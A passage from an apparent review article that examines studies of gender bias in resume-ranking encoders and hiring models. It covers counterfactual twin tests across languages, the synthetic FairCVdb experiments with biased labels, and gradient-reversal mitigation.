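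Runner-up mining also lowered men's share of the top ten, by 3.8 points when the resumes omitted gender and by 5.9 points when they included it. Yu and colleagues suggest that runner-ups are challenging negatives that do not always differ from the accepted resume in gender, so the ranker has to learn other distinctions. This explanation is reasonable, but at least two others fit the same numbers.

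The change of negatives also removed recruiters' rejections from the loss. In the original *ConFit*, Yu and colleagues used an earlier set of the same company's records. Adding rejected applicants as hard negatives raised nDCG@10 from 36.9 to 49.3, so a ranker evidently learns a great deal from rejections. If recruiters rejected women more readily than equally qualified men, the ranker would learn that bias too. Runner-up mining would remove part of the bias, but the rest would remain in the accepted pairs.

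Mining may instead correct the ranker's own errors. If the first-round ranker overrates men for engineering posts, more of the mined runner-ups for those posts will be men, and training on them as negatives will reduce the weight the ranker gives to masculine cues. This would happen whether the ranker learned to overrate men from hiring data or in pretraining. Counts of men and women among the rejected applicants and among the mined runner-ups would help decide between the two explanations, but the analysis includes neither.

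### Was the dataset a major cause?

Yu and colleagues believe dataset bias is a major cause of the disparity. As evidence, they cite the 72% male share and the uneven split between industries, which are both forms of sample imbalance. The 72% figure combines accepted and rejected resumes, so we can't tell from it whether recruiters accepted women at a lower rate than men. Label imbalance and label bias in these records are both unknown.

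If the rise in men's share when gender is restored isn't chance, it shows that the ranker uses gender, but not where the preference came from. The word "male" would help the ranker predict who matches an engineering post if most accepted engineers were men, or if recruiters favoured men over equally qualified women. It would also raise men's scores if the encoder had linked it to engineering in pretraining and fine-tuning had not removed the link. Any of these would produce a higher share of men in the second row of the table than in the first.

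Separating dataset imbalance from encoder bias would require at least a ranking from the encoder before fine-tuning, a ranker trained on balanced data, and results within each occupation. The analysis has none of these. The first would have taken little extra work, because Yu and colleagues had already run their two encoders, E5 and Jina-v2, without fine-tuning when they compared accuracy. They do not state which encoder the gender table describes.

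Their inference is still plausible, because an encoder's initial associations should fade as the number of labelled examples grows, and this ranker was trained on 48,096 decisions.

When the model was trained on rejected applicants with gender omitted, men made up 70.43% of its top ten, close to their 72% share of the training data. If the test pool had a similar share of men, the implicit gender cues left in the resumes did not lower women's rankings overall. An average over 200 posts can still hide opposite effects in different occupations.

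### Reference resumes and the later re-ranker

The gender table leaves out the reference resumes used in the full *ConFit v2* system. For each job post, Yu and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini examples of accepted resume–job pairs and ask it to write an ideal resume for the post. They add this reference resume to the post, and the encoder embeds the two as one text. The match score therefore partly measures how closely a candidate's resume resembles the one GPT-4o-mini wrote.

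The language model that writes the reference resume could introduce pretraining bias even if the encoder had none. If it gives its ideal engineer a career pattern more common among men, such as an unbroken run of full-time posts, real candidates with that pattern move closer to the job. The accepted resumes in the prompt could pass on recruiters' preferences in the same way. The reference resume can strongly affect the ranking. In a trial on a fifth of the training data, Yu and colleagues attached real resumes that human reviewers had rated as the best match for each post, and nDCG over the first 100 places rose from 44.2 to 73.1. Generated resumes raised it only to 46.0. Their effect on gender gaps is unknown because the table covers only ConFit\* and ConFit\* with runner-up mining.

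*ConFit v3* (2026) adds a language model that re-orders the top 20 resumes from *ConFit v2*. Yu and colleagues report nDCG and recall but no gender measure. They removed gender, names and age from the data, and warn that the system may inherit bias from both pretraining and the recruiting records. The *ConFit v2* shares don't apply to *ConFit v3* because the re-ranker changes which of the 20 candidates reach the top ten.

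Two steps in the re-ranker's training are worth testing for gender effects. The re-ranker, built on the open-weight model Qwen3, is first trained on rankings generated by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it can pick up Claude's associations as well as Qwen3's. Yu and colleagues also filtered these rankings, keeping only those that put the accepted candidate first, which limits Claude's influence where its rankings differed from recruiters' decisions.

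The second step filters the data for reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for moving the accepted candidate up. Each training example contains one accepted resume and three others. Yu and colleagues had an untrained Qwen3-8B rank each example five times and kept the example only if the accepted resume came first at least twice. This cut the data from about 11,700 examples to 4,300 and improved accuracy by removing noisy labels. But if the untrained model underrates women for some posts, the filter is more likely to discard examples in which a recruiter accepted a woman for such a post, and those are the examples best able to correct the model. Counting accepted men and women before and after filtering would show whether this happened.

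### A gap without recruiters' decisions

In *Identifying Words in Job Advertisements Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023), Kumar, Grosz and colleagues trained a ranker without hiring decisions and searched for the words in an advertisement that made it respond to a candidate's gender. They used 2,085 advertisements from UK job portals and 1,400 short biographies from a dataset called BIOS. A biography counted as a match if the person's current job was the one advertised, so recruiters' preferences could not affect the labels. The biographies were balanced by gender, with 50 men and 50 women for each of the 14 job titles.

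The ranker was a cross-encoder built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and reached an nDCG@10 of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The recall gap between suitable men and suitable women averaged 32.6 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues took the absolute value of the gap for each advertisement, so the average doesn't show which gender did better. Chance alone would also make this average positive, but with 50 suitable people of each gender, a random ordering would produce an average of at most about 8 percentage points.

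This gap arose in balanced data with no biased decisions behind it. The remaining possible causes are the associations BERT learned in pretraining, differences in how men's and women's biographies describe the same job, or both. The study's results can't distinguish between these causes because it doesn't report the recall gap for biographies with swapped gender cues.

Kumar and colleagues used swapped biographies to find "red-words", the words in an advertisement whose bias scores are above a threshold. They replaced every real name with "bob" or "alice", then made a counterfactual twin of each biography by swapping these names and words such as "he" and "she". For each version, they used integrated gradients to calculate how much every word in the advertisement contributed to the match score. This technique moves in small steps from a blank input to the real one and adds up how strongly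 the score responds to each word along the way. A word's bias score is based on the absolute difference between its contributions for the two versions. The method scales these differences to sum to one within an advertisement, drops those below the average, gives more weight to highly ranked candidates, and adds up the results.

At the strictest threshold, advertisements had about four to seven red-words on average, depending on the job. Most of these words described the work itself, such as "software" and "engineer", or "nursing" and "residents". Few were on an earlier list, compiled by social psychologists, of words that human readers associate with gender, such as "lead" and "support". On average, there was less than one shared word for every two advertisements. An employer who removes the psychologists' words may make an advertisement more welcoming to women without changing how a ranker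 treats female applicants.

However, the red-words are weak evidence about what causes the gap. Words like "nursing" contribute most to the score for any candidate, so their contributions can change the most when any part of the biography changes. Because the method ignores sign, a red-word could favour either gender. The lists also contained digits and common function words, which Kumar and colleagues could not fully explain. They did not delete the red-words and rank the candidates again, which would have tested whether the words cause the gap.

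*Mitigating Gender Bias in Job Ranking Systems Using Job Advertisement Neutrality* (Kumar, Masoudian and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, ranks advertisements for each candidate instead of candidates for each advertisement. It gives each occupation roughly its real UK gender balance and removes the person's profession from the biography. With BERT, nDCG@10 differed by 0.117 between men and women. Swapping the explicit gender cues changed a candidate's result by only 0.027 on average. If the change is about as large for women as for men, giving everyone the same names and pronouns would close less than a quarter of the gap.

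Kumar and colleagues also balanced men and women within each occupation by weighted sampling during training. This did not shrink the gap, which went from 0.117 to 0.126 with BERT and from 0.138 to 0.145 with DistilRoBERTa. On this data, neither the explicit cues nor the gender imbalance in the training sample accounts for most of the difference, but occupation might. If the follow-up's 2,085 advertisements have the same mix of jobs as the 2023 set, about 44% are for software engineers, most of whom are men. A ranker that matches people more accurately in fields with many advertisements would then give men better results on average even if it ignored gender, and balancing men and women within each occupation would not change that.

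## Tests of encoders that have seen no hiring decisions

If an encoder ranks counterfactual twins differently before it has seen any of an employer's decisions, the cause must lie in its earlier training. The candidate pool can't be the cause, because both twins compete against the same people. A twin test on the original encoder therefore gives the most direct evidence of encoder bias, and a developer can run it before collecting any hiring data.

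Equal ranks don't clear the encoder, though, because biased hiring labels can still draw on any gender signal it carries.

"Earlier training" usually includes a second stage. After pretraining, developers tune a search encoder on general retrieval data, such as questions paired with the passages that answer them. Some of this data may be about jobs, and some may be synthetic text from another language model. A gap between twins can come from either stage. Both stages precede training on the employer's own data, so for the employer the gap counts as encoder bias.

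### Names on English resumes

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ran an early large test of this kind in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They took 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions from public datasets, covering nine occupations from chief executive to secondary school teacher. They made 80 versions of each resume, each with a different first name at the top. The names were 40 women's and 40 men's names, each associated with either Black or White people. The surname was always Williams, whose bearers are about equally likely to be Black or White.

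Three encoders scored the resumes by their cosine similarity to job descriptions. Wilson and Caliskan selected the top 10% for each description and used a chi-square test to check whether men's and women's names appeared equally often. Three encoders and nine occupations gave 27 tests. Men's names appeared significantly more often in 14 of them (51.9%) and women's names in three (11.1%). The other ten (37%) showed no significant difference.

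All three encoders (E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral) started from the same language model, Mistral-7B. In April 2024 they were the best open encoders of their size at retrieval, but newer ones have since replaced them. The three tests that favoured women all came from GritLM, so two encoders built on one language model can favour different genders without any hiring data. Since the encoders share their pretraining, this difference must come from the later general tuning or from the input format each one requires. GritLM's developers used no synthetic data and combined the contrastive loss with next-word prediction.

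GritLM favoured women's names for engineers, for marketing and sales managers, and for a mixed group of other sales workers. Only 15% of US workers in the engineering category are women, so its preference did not simply follow the gender balance of the occupation. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that these encoders treat men as a default instead of matching each gender to its typical jobs. In terms of the earlier product r·j, job posts would then lie slightly towards the male side whatever the occupation. Nine occupations is a small sample for testing this pattern.

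The results within each race complicate the overall figure:

| Names compared | Men's names favoured | Women's names favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| White only | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Black only | 4 | 18 | 5 |

Men's names won most of the decided tests overall, but women's names won more within each race. At least five of the 14 overall wins for men's names came in tests where they had no significant win among either White or Black names. This can happen because the top 10% of the combined list has a different cut-off from the top 10% of White or Black names alone, and because small differences within each race can become significant in the larger combined sample. Even so, 51.9% is a poor summary of how these encoders treat women, since the same encoder could favour men in a mixed pool and women in a pool of one race.

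The results also depend on how common the chosen names are. Wilson and Caliskan first used White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text collection as the Black names, to reflect the US population. The encoders favored White names in 85.1% of these race tests. When Wilson and Caliskan switched to White names that were as frequent as the Black ones, the encoders favored Black names in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%.

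They describe this reversal for race, but name frequency could affect the gender comparison too. In their list, the median Black man's name appears more than three times as often in the text collection as the median Black woman's name. Some of the women's names, such as May and Hope, are also ordinary English words. An encoder may respond to a name's frequency and its ordinary meaning as well as to its gender.

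Finally, Wilson and Caliskan cut each resume to a name and a job title. Men's names still had a statistically significant advantage in 14 tests, but women's names now had one in nine tests instead of three. A name makes up a larger part of a short text, so it has more influence on the embedding. An audit that uses short profiles can therefore find more bias than one that uses full resumes.

### From significance to size

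The number of significant tests is a poor measure of the size of the gap, because a very large sample can make a tiny difference significant. For accountants, Wilson and Caliskan had 133 resumes, 80 names and 99 job descriptions. If one test pooled the top 10% for all 99 descriptions, it counted about 105,000 selections. A split of 50.4% to 49.6% would then be statistically significant but too small for a recruiter to notice.

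Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed the 2024 data to measure size and uncertainty. They compared White men with Black men, so their figures don't measure a gender gap, but they show that a disparity can vary widely in size even when every test is significant. The original analysis had found a significant preference for White men's names over Black men's names in all 27 tests. In the reanalysis, GritLM's top 50 had an average impact ratio of 0.763 (here the lower selection rate divided by the higher). Individual lists ranged from 0.042, which is almost complete exclusion, to exactly 1.

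The ratio fell below 0.80 in 55% of the lists. Wilson and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.666, based on the smallest difference a chi-square test would detect, and only 21% of the lists fell below it. So a preference that was significant in every test produced a large gap in some lists and little or none in others.

These percentages need to be compared with chance. The ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, so any random difference between the rates puts it below 1, whichever group is favored. If 50 places went at random to candidates from a large, evenly split pool, the average ratio would be about 0.81, and about 48% of lists would fall below 0.80. Chance probably matters less in this data, because copies of the same resume under different names tend to rank together, which balances the list. Even so, the 55% can't be read as the share of lists in which the encoder discriminated.

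The reanalysis gives no equivalent figure for women and men. In the original study, gender differences were smaller than racial ones, so the average gender ratio was probably closer to 1. Fairness results for hiring tools often omit uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues reviewed 28 sets of these results and found that 21 gave single numbers with no measure of variability.

### Grammatical gender in five languages

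The Malt benchmark of November 2026 tests newer encoders with different cues. Jouanneau and colleagues used a language model to write 4,019 freelancer profiles, based on patterns in 660,000 real ones. They made 669 counterfactual twins, about one for each of 134 occupations in each of five languages (English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch). A human annotator checked that the edits had changed only gender cues. Eleven encoders ranked the profiles for 200 project briefs and 200 short search queries.

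The table shows five encoders' results on project briefs, using the three measures described earlier. The top-ten column covers only cases in which at least one twin reached the top ten. A negative direction means the encoder favours masculine versions.

| Encoder | Average shift in English (places) | Average shift in French (places) | Both twins in top ten, French | Direction, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
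| E5 (base) | 0.41 | 525 | 20% | −0.99 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 0.01 | 198 | 42% | −0.82 |
| BGE-m3 | 0.17 | 152 | 59% | −0.36 |
| Arctic Embed v2 (large) | 0.04 | 114 | 74% | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 Embedding (0.6B) | 0.46 | 106 | 83% | −0.22 |

In English, every encoder shifted the twins by less than one place on average, and the twins always reached the top ten together. In Dutch, all shifts rounded to 0.00. Across the 11 encoders, the average shift was much larger in the other three languages, ranging from 106 to 525 places in French, from 80 to 471 in Spanish and from 97 to 457 in German.

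Most of these large shifts happen far down the ranking, where no recruiter looks, so the top-ten column is more informative. With E5 (base), when one version of a French profile reached the top ten, its twin in the other grammatical gender usually did not. With Qwen3, the most stable encoder in French, the twin missed the top ten in 17% of such cases.

A large shift doesn't always favour men. Arctic Embed (medium) moved French twins by 162 places on average, but its direction index was −0.03, so masculine and feminine versions gained about equally. Such a shift would cause little or no gap between the groups, though individual candidates would still gain or lose places because of their gender. Arctic Embed (large) favoured feminine versions in Spanish, with an index of 0.40. Qwen3 favoured masculine versions in French and Spanish on project briefs but feminine ones on short queries, so an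 audit that used only one kind of query would have missed the reversal.

The difference between languages comes largely from how much of the text differs between twins. In French, every word changes when "un consultant expérimenté spécialisé" becomes "une consultante expérimentée spécialisée". In English, "an experienced specialised consultant" stays the same, and a profile in the first person may contain no gendered pronouns either. The English result therefore shows only that changing a few pronouns has almost no effect. English encoders may still respond to gender, because the test left out names and included few other signs of it. Jouanneau and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Dutch, where professional titles are increasingly gender-neutral.

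An encoder can also be stable because it hasn't learned the grammar well enough to respond to it. Arctic Embed (small) always kept both Spanish twins in the top ten, but its developers trained it mainly on English. Jouanneau and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness. Among the multilingual encoders, size was a poor predictor of fairness. BGE-m3 and Arctic Embed v2 have the same number of parameters, but BGE-m3 favoured masculine versions far more consistently.

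The fairness tests cover only encoders as their developers released them. Jouanneau and colleagues also fine-tuned Arctic Embed v2, raising its nDCG@10 on real test data from 0.42 to 0.57 when they used Malt's historical data and to 0.54 when they used their synthetic data instead. They had the twins available but reported only retrieval quality for the tuned versions, so the benchmark results don't show whether a gap between twins survives training on hiring data.

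### Matching word forms or a preference for men?

A masculine profile may rank higher in French because the encoder associates the work with men. It may also rank higher because the client's brief uses the masculine form of the job title, which matches the profile's wording more closely. The twin test gives the same result in both cases, but the remedies differ. The client can fix a mismatch of word forms by using both forms in the brief.

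García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) collected data that helps to separate dataset imbalance from encoder bias in *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*. They translated a set of English job titles into masculine and feminine forms in Spanish, German, French and Portuguese. They used five multilingual encoders, without fine-tuning, to rank other job titles by similarity to each form. They ran every search twice, first on a list of masculine titles and then on a list of feminine ones.

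Their main measure is rank-biased overlap. It averages the share of titles that two rankings have in common among the first one, the first two, the first three and so on down the whole list. Identical rankings score 1, and two random orderings of a long list would score about 0.5. On the masculine list, the overlap between the rankings for masculine and feminine titles ranged from 0.89 to 0.95. On the feminine list, the lowest overlap was 0.83, for one encoder in German. The encoder with the highest average overlap, MiniLM, was also the least accurate, so a developer can't choose an encoder by this score alone.

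An overlap of 0.9 across thousands of titles can hide differences at the top of the ranking. For one encoder in Spanish, the worst case García-Sardiña and colleagues found was the word for "lawyer". The first 20 results for the masculine "abogado" were mostly legal specialisms, with two assistant or associate posts, while those for the feminine "abogada" included eight junior posts, one of them a legal internship. The study ranked jobs for a person instead of people for a job, but the same similarity score is used for both.

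In Spanish, all five encoders were more accurate with masculine queries when the list was masculine, and four of the five were more accurate with feminine queries when the list was feminine. Agreement between word forms therefore explains much of the Spanish difference. In French, all five encoders were more accurate with masculine queries on both lists, so agreement can't be the whole explanation there. However, the researchers corrected only the Spanish translations by hand, so mistranslated feminine titles could also have lowered accuracy in French.

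### An average near zero

*Automating inequality?*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences on November 16, 2026, tests chat models as both writers and screeners of resumes. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) gives the main results, drawing on the paper and a Bocconi University report. Six language models wrote 35,280 resumes for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate's gender in the prompt and separated the effect of the writing from that of the later evaluation.

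The average gap in screening scores was close to zero because differences between occupations cancelled out. Women scored lower than men in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones. The product r·j predicts this pattern, and there was weak evidence of it in Kitahara and Yamaguchi's small chat models. An employer that hires mainly engineers could see a clear gap even if the model's average gap across occupations is close to zero. A test based on the employer's own mix of jobs is therefore better than one based on an even sample of occupations.

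Even after the researchers removed direct references to gender from the resumes the models wrote, a classifier could identify the assigned gender with 81% accuracy, so the models had written differently for men and women. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports that the biases accumulate from writing to preselection. A twin test that keeps the wording fixed measures only the screening stage, so it misses bias added during writing. If applicants use chat models to write their resumes, a ranker can receive gender cues that neither the applicant nor the employer chose.

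Telling the models to be gender-neutral left much of the bias in place. Giving them more specific details about education and experience reduced some of the differences in the resumes they wrote, presumably because they had less to invent, but didn't remove all the differences in assessment. ABC Color's *La IA refleja estereotipos de género al hacer currículos* (2026) reports that the models' pay suggestions also differed by gender. The experiments used English text and the US labour market, and did not follow any real hiring decisions.

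Other work on chat models has found an overall preference for women. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a summary by the researchers who ran the study, describes a 2025 experiment with about 361,000 fictitious resumes. Leading models favoured female candidates and disadvantaged Black men when qualifications were the same. The encoders Wilson and Caliskan tested also ranked Black men's names low, but favoured men's names overall.

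Results from chat models don't transfer directly to embedding rankers. A chat model can identify the task as judging job applicants, and its developers may have trained it to avoid discrimination. Chat models that compare resumes side by side can also show positional bias, where the order of the resumes affects the choice. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) covers both this and gender bias. An embedding ranker scores each resume separately, so their order can't affect the scores. Chat-model results matter most for systems that use a chat model to re-order a shortlist or rewrite resumes.

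### Why the tests disagree

The type of cue accounts for part of the disagreement. Names, pronouns and grammatical endings reach the encoder as different tokens, and each carries information besides gender. A name also suggests race and age, while a feminine ending changes the job title itself. In the November 2026 experiments, a stated gender and a gendered name did not always produce the same pattern in otherwise similar tests. Auditors should therefore test with the cues that the ranker will receive. If a system deletes names before it creates embeddings, for example, a name-swap test measures a problem that the system no longer has.

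The encoder's age also matters, but its effect is hard to isolate. Wilson and Caliskan's encoders and Malt's newer ones went through different tests, so comparing the two studies can't show whether encoders have improved. The Malt benchmark, however, runs the same test on encoders of different ages. The three E5 encoders, from a family first published in 2022, moved French twins by 310 to 525 places on project briefs. Two recent encoders built on language models, Qwen3 and PPLX Embed, moved them by 106 and 122 places. The newer encoders are more stable, though their shifts are still far from zero, and they also differ from the E5 encoders in training data and architecture.

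A small change in score can also produce a large change in rank. In Wilson and Caliskan's data, resumes from the right occupation scored only 0.044 higher on average than resumes from other occupations, so the difference of 0.03 in the earlier r·j example would be large.

The August 2026 counterfactual audit by Yashwant and colleagues found even smaller score changes. All nine altered identities raised the average score, by between 0.0013 and 0.0074, but moved candidates by 4.3 to 5.3 places out of 100. The identity with the largest rank changes, the older woman with a disability, also had the largest average score increase, so the movement in rank isn't evidence of a penalty against her.

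This audit can't isolate encoder bias either, because its encoder had already been fine-tuned on pairs of jobs and resumes, which could account for any effect. A language model also rewrote each resume into fixed fields before it reached the encoder. The rewriting may have removed names and other identity details, and random variation in it could explain some of the changes in rank. Rewriting and ranking the unchanged resumes a second time would show how many places candidates move by chance.

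## Experiments with deliberately biased hiring labels

Twin tests on an untouched encoder leave out the hiring labels. With real labels, the selective labels problem prevents anyone from measuring how far recruiters' decisions departed from merit. In a synthetic dataset, researchers write the rule that scores the candidates, so they can add a penalty for women, train a ranker on the penalised scores, and compare its ranking with the one based on the unpenalised scores. *D-BIAS* (2022) likewise explains that it uses 4,000 invented job candidates because its designers know exactly how the data were generated.

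### The FairCVdb dataset

Most of these experiments use FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic resumes from the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid. The first version, from *Bias in Multimodal AI* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020), gives each profile a face photograph and 12 merit fields, such as education, experience and languages. The second, from *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2023), cuts the merit fields to seven and adds a name and a short biography taken from the web.

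The biographies cover ten occupations in four sectors. Each sector has 6,000 profiles, with equal numbers of men and women. Single occupations may be less even, since healthcare combines nurses and surgeons, but the score depends only on the sector:

T = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ + αₛS + β

Here the xᵢ are the merit fields, S is the sector's suitability for the job, and β is a small random error. Peña and colleagues set the merit weights αᵢ after consulting a recruitment expert. Gender doesn't appear in the formula, so men and women have nearly the same distribution of true scores. A second, gender-biased score penalizes every woman. Each profile also has two biographies, the original and a version without explicit gender cues such as names and pronouns.

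Neither paper gives the size of the penalty. *Symbolic AI for XAI* (Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2020), which used the first version, describes it as a constant, with every man getting an extra 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This has the same effect on the ranking as taking 0.2 from every woman. *FairCVtest Demo* (2020) describes an interactive version in which the user sets the amount of bias.

The penalty seems to be smaller in the version with biographies, and we can estimate it from a later experiment. For a 2025 bachelor's thesis, *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment*, Petkova trained a model on the biased scores. Its predictions differed from the biased scores by 0.018 on average and from the unbiased ones by 0.050. The two sets of scores must therefore differ by between 0.032 and 0.068 on average. If only the women's scores differ, and women are half of the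 test set, the women's average penalty is between about 0.06 and 0.14.

### Biased labels need a gender signal

The 2020 experiments varied the labels and the gender signal separately. Peña and colleagues trained a small neural network on 19,200 profiles, used it to rank the other 4,800, and counted the men in the top 100.

| Training scores | Gender signal in the input | Men in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
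| Unbiased | Gender field | 51% |
| Biased | None | 50% |
| Biased | Face photograph | 77% |
| Biased | Gender field | 87% |

A gender gap appeared only when the scores were biased and the network could also detect gender. The photograph gave it enough information to do so, even though the model that processed the photograph was trained only to recognise faces. This is the interaction described earlier, in which biased labels produce a gap through any gender information in the input.

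Text can supply that signal too. In *Exploring Fusion Techniques in Multimodal AI-Based Recruitment*, Swati, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) trained separate models on the biographies, the photographs and the merit fields. When trained on gender-biased scores, the text and image models favoured men, but the merit-only model did not. Swati and colleagues recommend merging all three inputs early in the network because this came closest to the target scores. But in the biased setting, the target scores include the penalty, so a close match is not evidence of fairness.

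Training on biased labels also strengthens the gender signal inside the ranker. In the 2023 experiments, Peña and colleagues tried to predict gender from the first layer that combined text, photograph and merit fields. Their classifiers were right 62% to 65% of the time when the ranker had trained on unbiased scores, and 86% to 90% when it had trained on biased ones, although the inputs were the same. Men made up 51.9% of the top 1,000 with unbiased scores and 72.9% with biased scores. So a ranker can carry some gender information and still produce almost no gap, if that information doesn't help it predict its training labels.

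### Nine encoders trained on the same biased scores

If the text embedding supplies the signal, the choice of encoder might change the gap. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (July 2026) with nine encoders: two that give each word a fixed vector (fastText and GloVe), three general language models, two sentence encoders and two commercial encoders from OpenAI. They did not test any of the newer encoders in the Malt benchmark, such as Qwen3.

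The researchers froze each encoder and trained a neural network to predict the biased score from the biography embedding and the merit fields. The network then ranked the 4,800 test profiles. Recall is the proportion of the true top 100, the profiles with the highest unbiased scores, that the network also ranked in its top 100. The published figures imply that the true top 100 contains 49 men and 51 women.

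| Encoder | Recall gap, original biographies (points) | Recall gap, scrubbed biographies (points) | Accuracy of gender prediction, scrubbed biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 57 | 19 | 75% |
| GloVe | 63 | 21 | 76% |
| BERT | 53 | 15 | 77% |
| RoBERTa | 55 | 13 | 77% |
| MPNet | 55 | 15 | 77% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 49 | 13 | 75% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 53 | 21 | 75% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 49 | 15 | 80% |
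| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 53 | 9 | 77% |

Every gap favours men. With BERT and the original biographies, for example, the ranker found 45 of the 49 qualified men but only 20 of the 51 qualified women. With scrubbed biographies, it found 40 of the men and 34 of the women.

Sample imbalance can't explain these gaps, because the data contain equal numbers of men and women, both overall and in each sector. With the original biographies, the gap differed by at most 14 points between encoders. Scrubbing names and pronouns from the biographies reduced the gap by 32 to 44 points, depending on the encoder. A developer with biased labels would therefore have reduced the gap more by scrubbing than by switching to any other encoder tested.

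A classifier given the scrubbed biography embedding and the merit fields still predicted gender correctly 75% to 80% of the time, compared with 97% or more for original biographies. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) also reports that gender can still be recovered from anonymised German resumes written by language models, though such leakage alone doesn't prove that a ranker uses gender.

The remaining gap is about the size expected from this accuracy. For a frozen encoder and a linear scorer, the learned penalty is R² × d under the earlier formula, where R² is the share of the variation in gender that the embedding predicts. If a classifier is right 75% to 80% of the time on balanced groups, its predictions alone account for about 25% to 36% of that variation. The average recall gap after scrubbing was 16 points, or 29% of the original 54. This is only a rough check, because the scorer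 was not linear and a recall gap need not shrink in proportion to the penalty.

Chance also affects the smaller gaps. With about 50 qualified people of each gender, a recall gap has a standard error of about nine points, so the nine-point result for OpenAI's small encoder could be due to chance. All nine encoders ranked the same test profiles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent tests would give. The drop from 54 to 16 points, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

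### Different fairness settings for each text

The comparison between original and scrubbed biographies has a complication. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys did not simply choose the most accurate version of each model. They tuned the training settings to minimise

average error + α × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if men's and women's predicted scores have the same distribution and grows as the distributions move apart. The fairness weight α sets how much that matters. They tried several values from 0 to 5, discarded models that another model beat on both error and KL, and took the fairest one whose error stayed within a set limit. The limit was 30% above the error at α = 0 for original biographies, but only 10% for scrubbed ones.

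The chosen weights ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 for original biographies and from 0.1 to 2 for scrubbed ones. The heavier weights could therefore explain some of the improvement after scrubbing, but the fastText result suggests they aren't the main reason. The fastText model's weight fell from 0.2 to 0.1 after scrubbing and its error limit became stricter, but its recall gap still shrank from 57 to 19 points.

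The large gaps with original biographies come from models selected partly for fairness, so a developer who selected only for accuracy on the biased scores would probably see larger gaps.

### The same encoders with fair labels

All nine encoders were trained with biased scores only, so the study cannot separate the encoder's contribution from the labels'. Separating them requires a model with the same encoder, the same biographies and unbiased scores. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) ran this control in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* for two of the nine encoders, BERT and RoBERTa. They froze both encoders and kept the explicit gender cues in the biographies.

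| Encoder | Training scores | Men in the top 500 | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Unbiased | 48.6% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| BERT | Biased | 69.4% | 87.6% | 54.8% |
| RoBERTa | Unbiased | 47.8% | 74.0% | 77.2% |
| RoBERTa | Biased | 67.0% | 83.6% | 56.0% |

With fair labels, recall was about three points higher for women than for men. With biased labels, it was lower for women by 33 points with BERT and 28 with RoBERTa. Only the labels changed between the two runs, so the label penalty accounts for essentially the whole gap in this set-up. The encoder provided the signal that let the model learn the penalty, but it showed no preference for men of its own.

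The gaps are smaller than in the 2026 study partly because the cut-off is less strict. If scores follow a bell curve, the penalty that leaves 31% women in BERT's top 500 would leave about 24% in a top 100. The 2026 study's figures for the original biographies correspond to 19% to 25% women in the top 100.

This result is good evidence about biased labels but weak evidence about encoder bias in general. FairCVdb has no job posts and the network learns its scoring rule from scratch, so an encoder that places women's resumes further from engineering posts cannot directly lower their scores. In the toy model of fine-tuning, this is equivalent to starting with no gender weight. A ranker that uses cosine similarity, or fine-tunes the encoder on a few hundred decisions, starts with whatever gender weight the encoder already has. BERT and RoBERTa also date from 2018 and 2019. The 2023 experiments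 provide a similar control for fastText, because Peña and colleagues used its word vectors for the biographies and trained on both sets of scores, although their ranker also received the photographs. None of these studies includes such a control for the other six encoders.

### Gradient reversal

An employer with biased labels usually can't replace them with fair ones. Gradient reversal instead tries to stop the ranker from using gender while it trains on the biased labels. In the version that Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested, the pretrained encoder stays frozen, and the network above it has shared layers followed by two outputs, one for the score and one for gender. Each training step works as follows:

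1. The shared layers combine the biography embedding and the merit fields into one vector.
2. From this vector, one output predicts the biased score and the other predicts the candidate's gender.
3. The training program calculates the two errors, L_score and L_gender, and works out how each weight in the network affects them.
4. It adjusts the gender output in the usual way, so that it gets better at predicting gender.
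5. Before the gender correction reaches the shared layers, the program reverses its sign. The shared layers therefore change in the direction that makes gender harder to predict, while still learning to predict the score.

For the weights θ of the shared layers, one step of size η is

θ ← θ − η × ( ∂L_score/∂θ − λ × ∂L_gender/∂θ )

Ordinary training on both tasks would have a plus sign in front of λ, which controls the strength of the reversal. When the labels are biased, the two parts of the update conflict because gender helps predict a penalised score. The network keeps the gender signal if λ is too small, but a λ that is too large may make it discard useful information as well.

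The table gives results for all nine encoders. The numbers of women are calculated from the published ratios, assuming women were the smaller group in every top 100.

| Biographies | Training | Recall gap, range (points) | Recall gap, average (points) | Women in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 49–63 | 54 | 19–25 |
| Original | Gradient reversal | 19–49 | 31 | 26–41 |
| Scrubbed | Standard | 9–21 | 16 | 40–48 |
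| Scrubbed | Gradient reversal | 11–25 | 19 | 39–47 |

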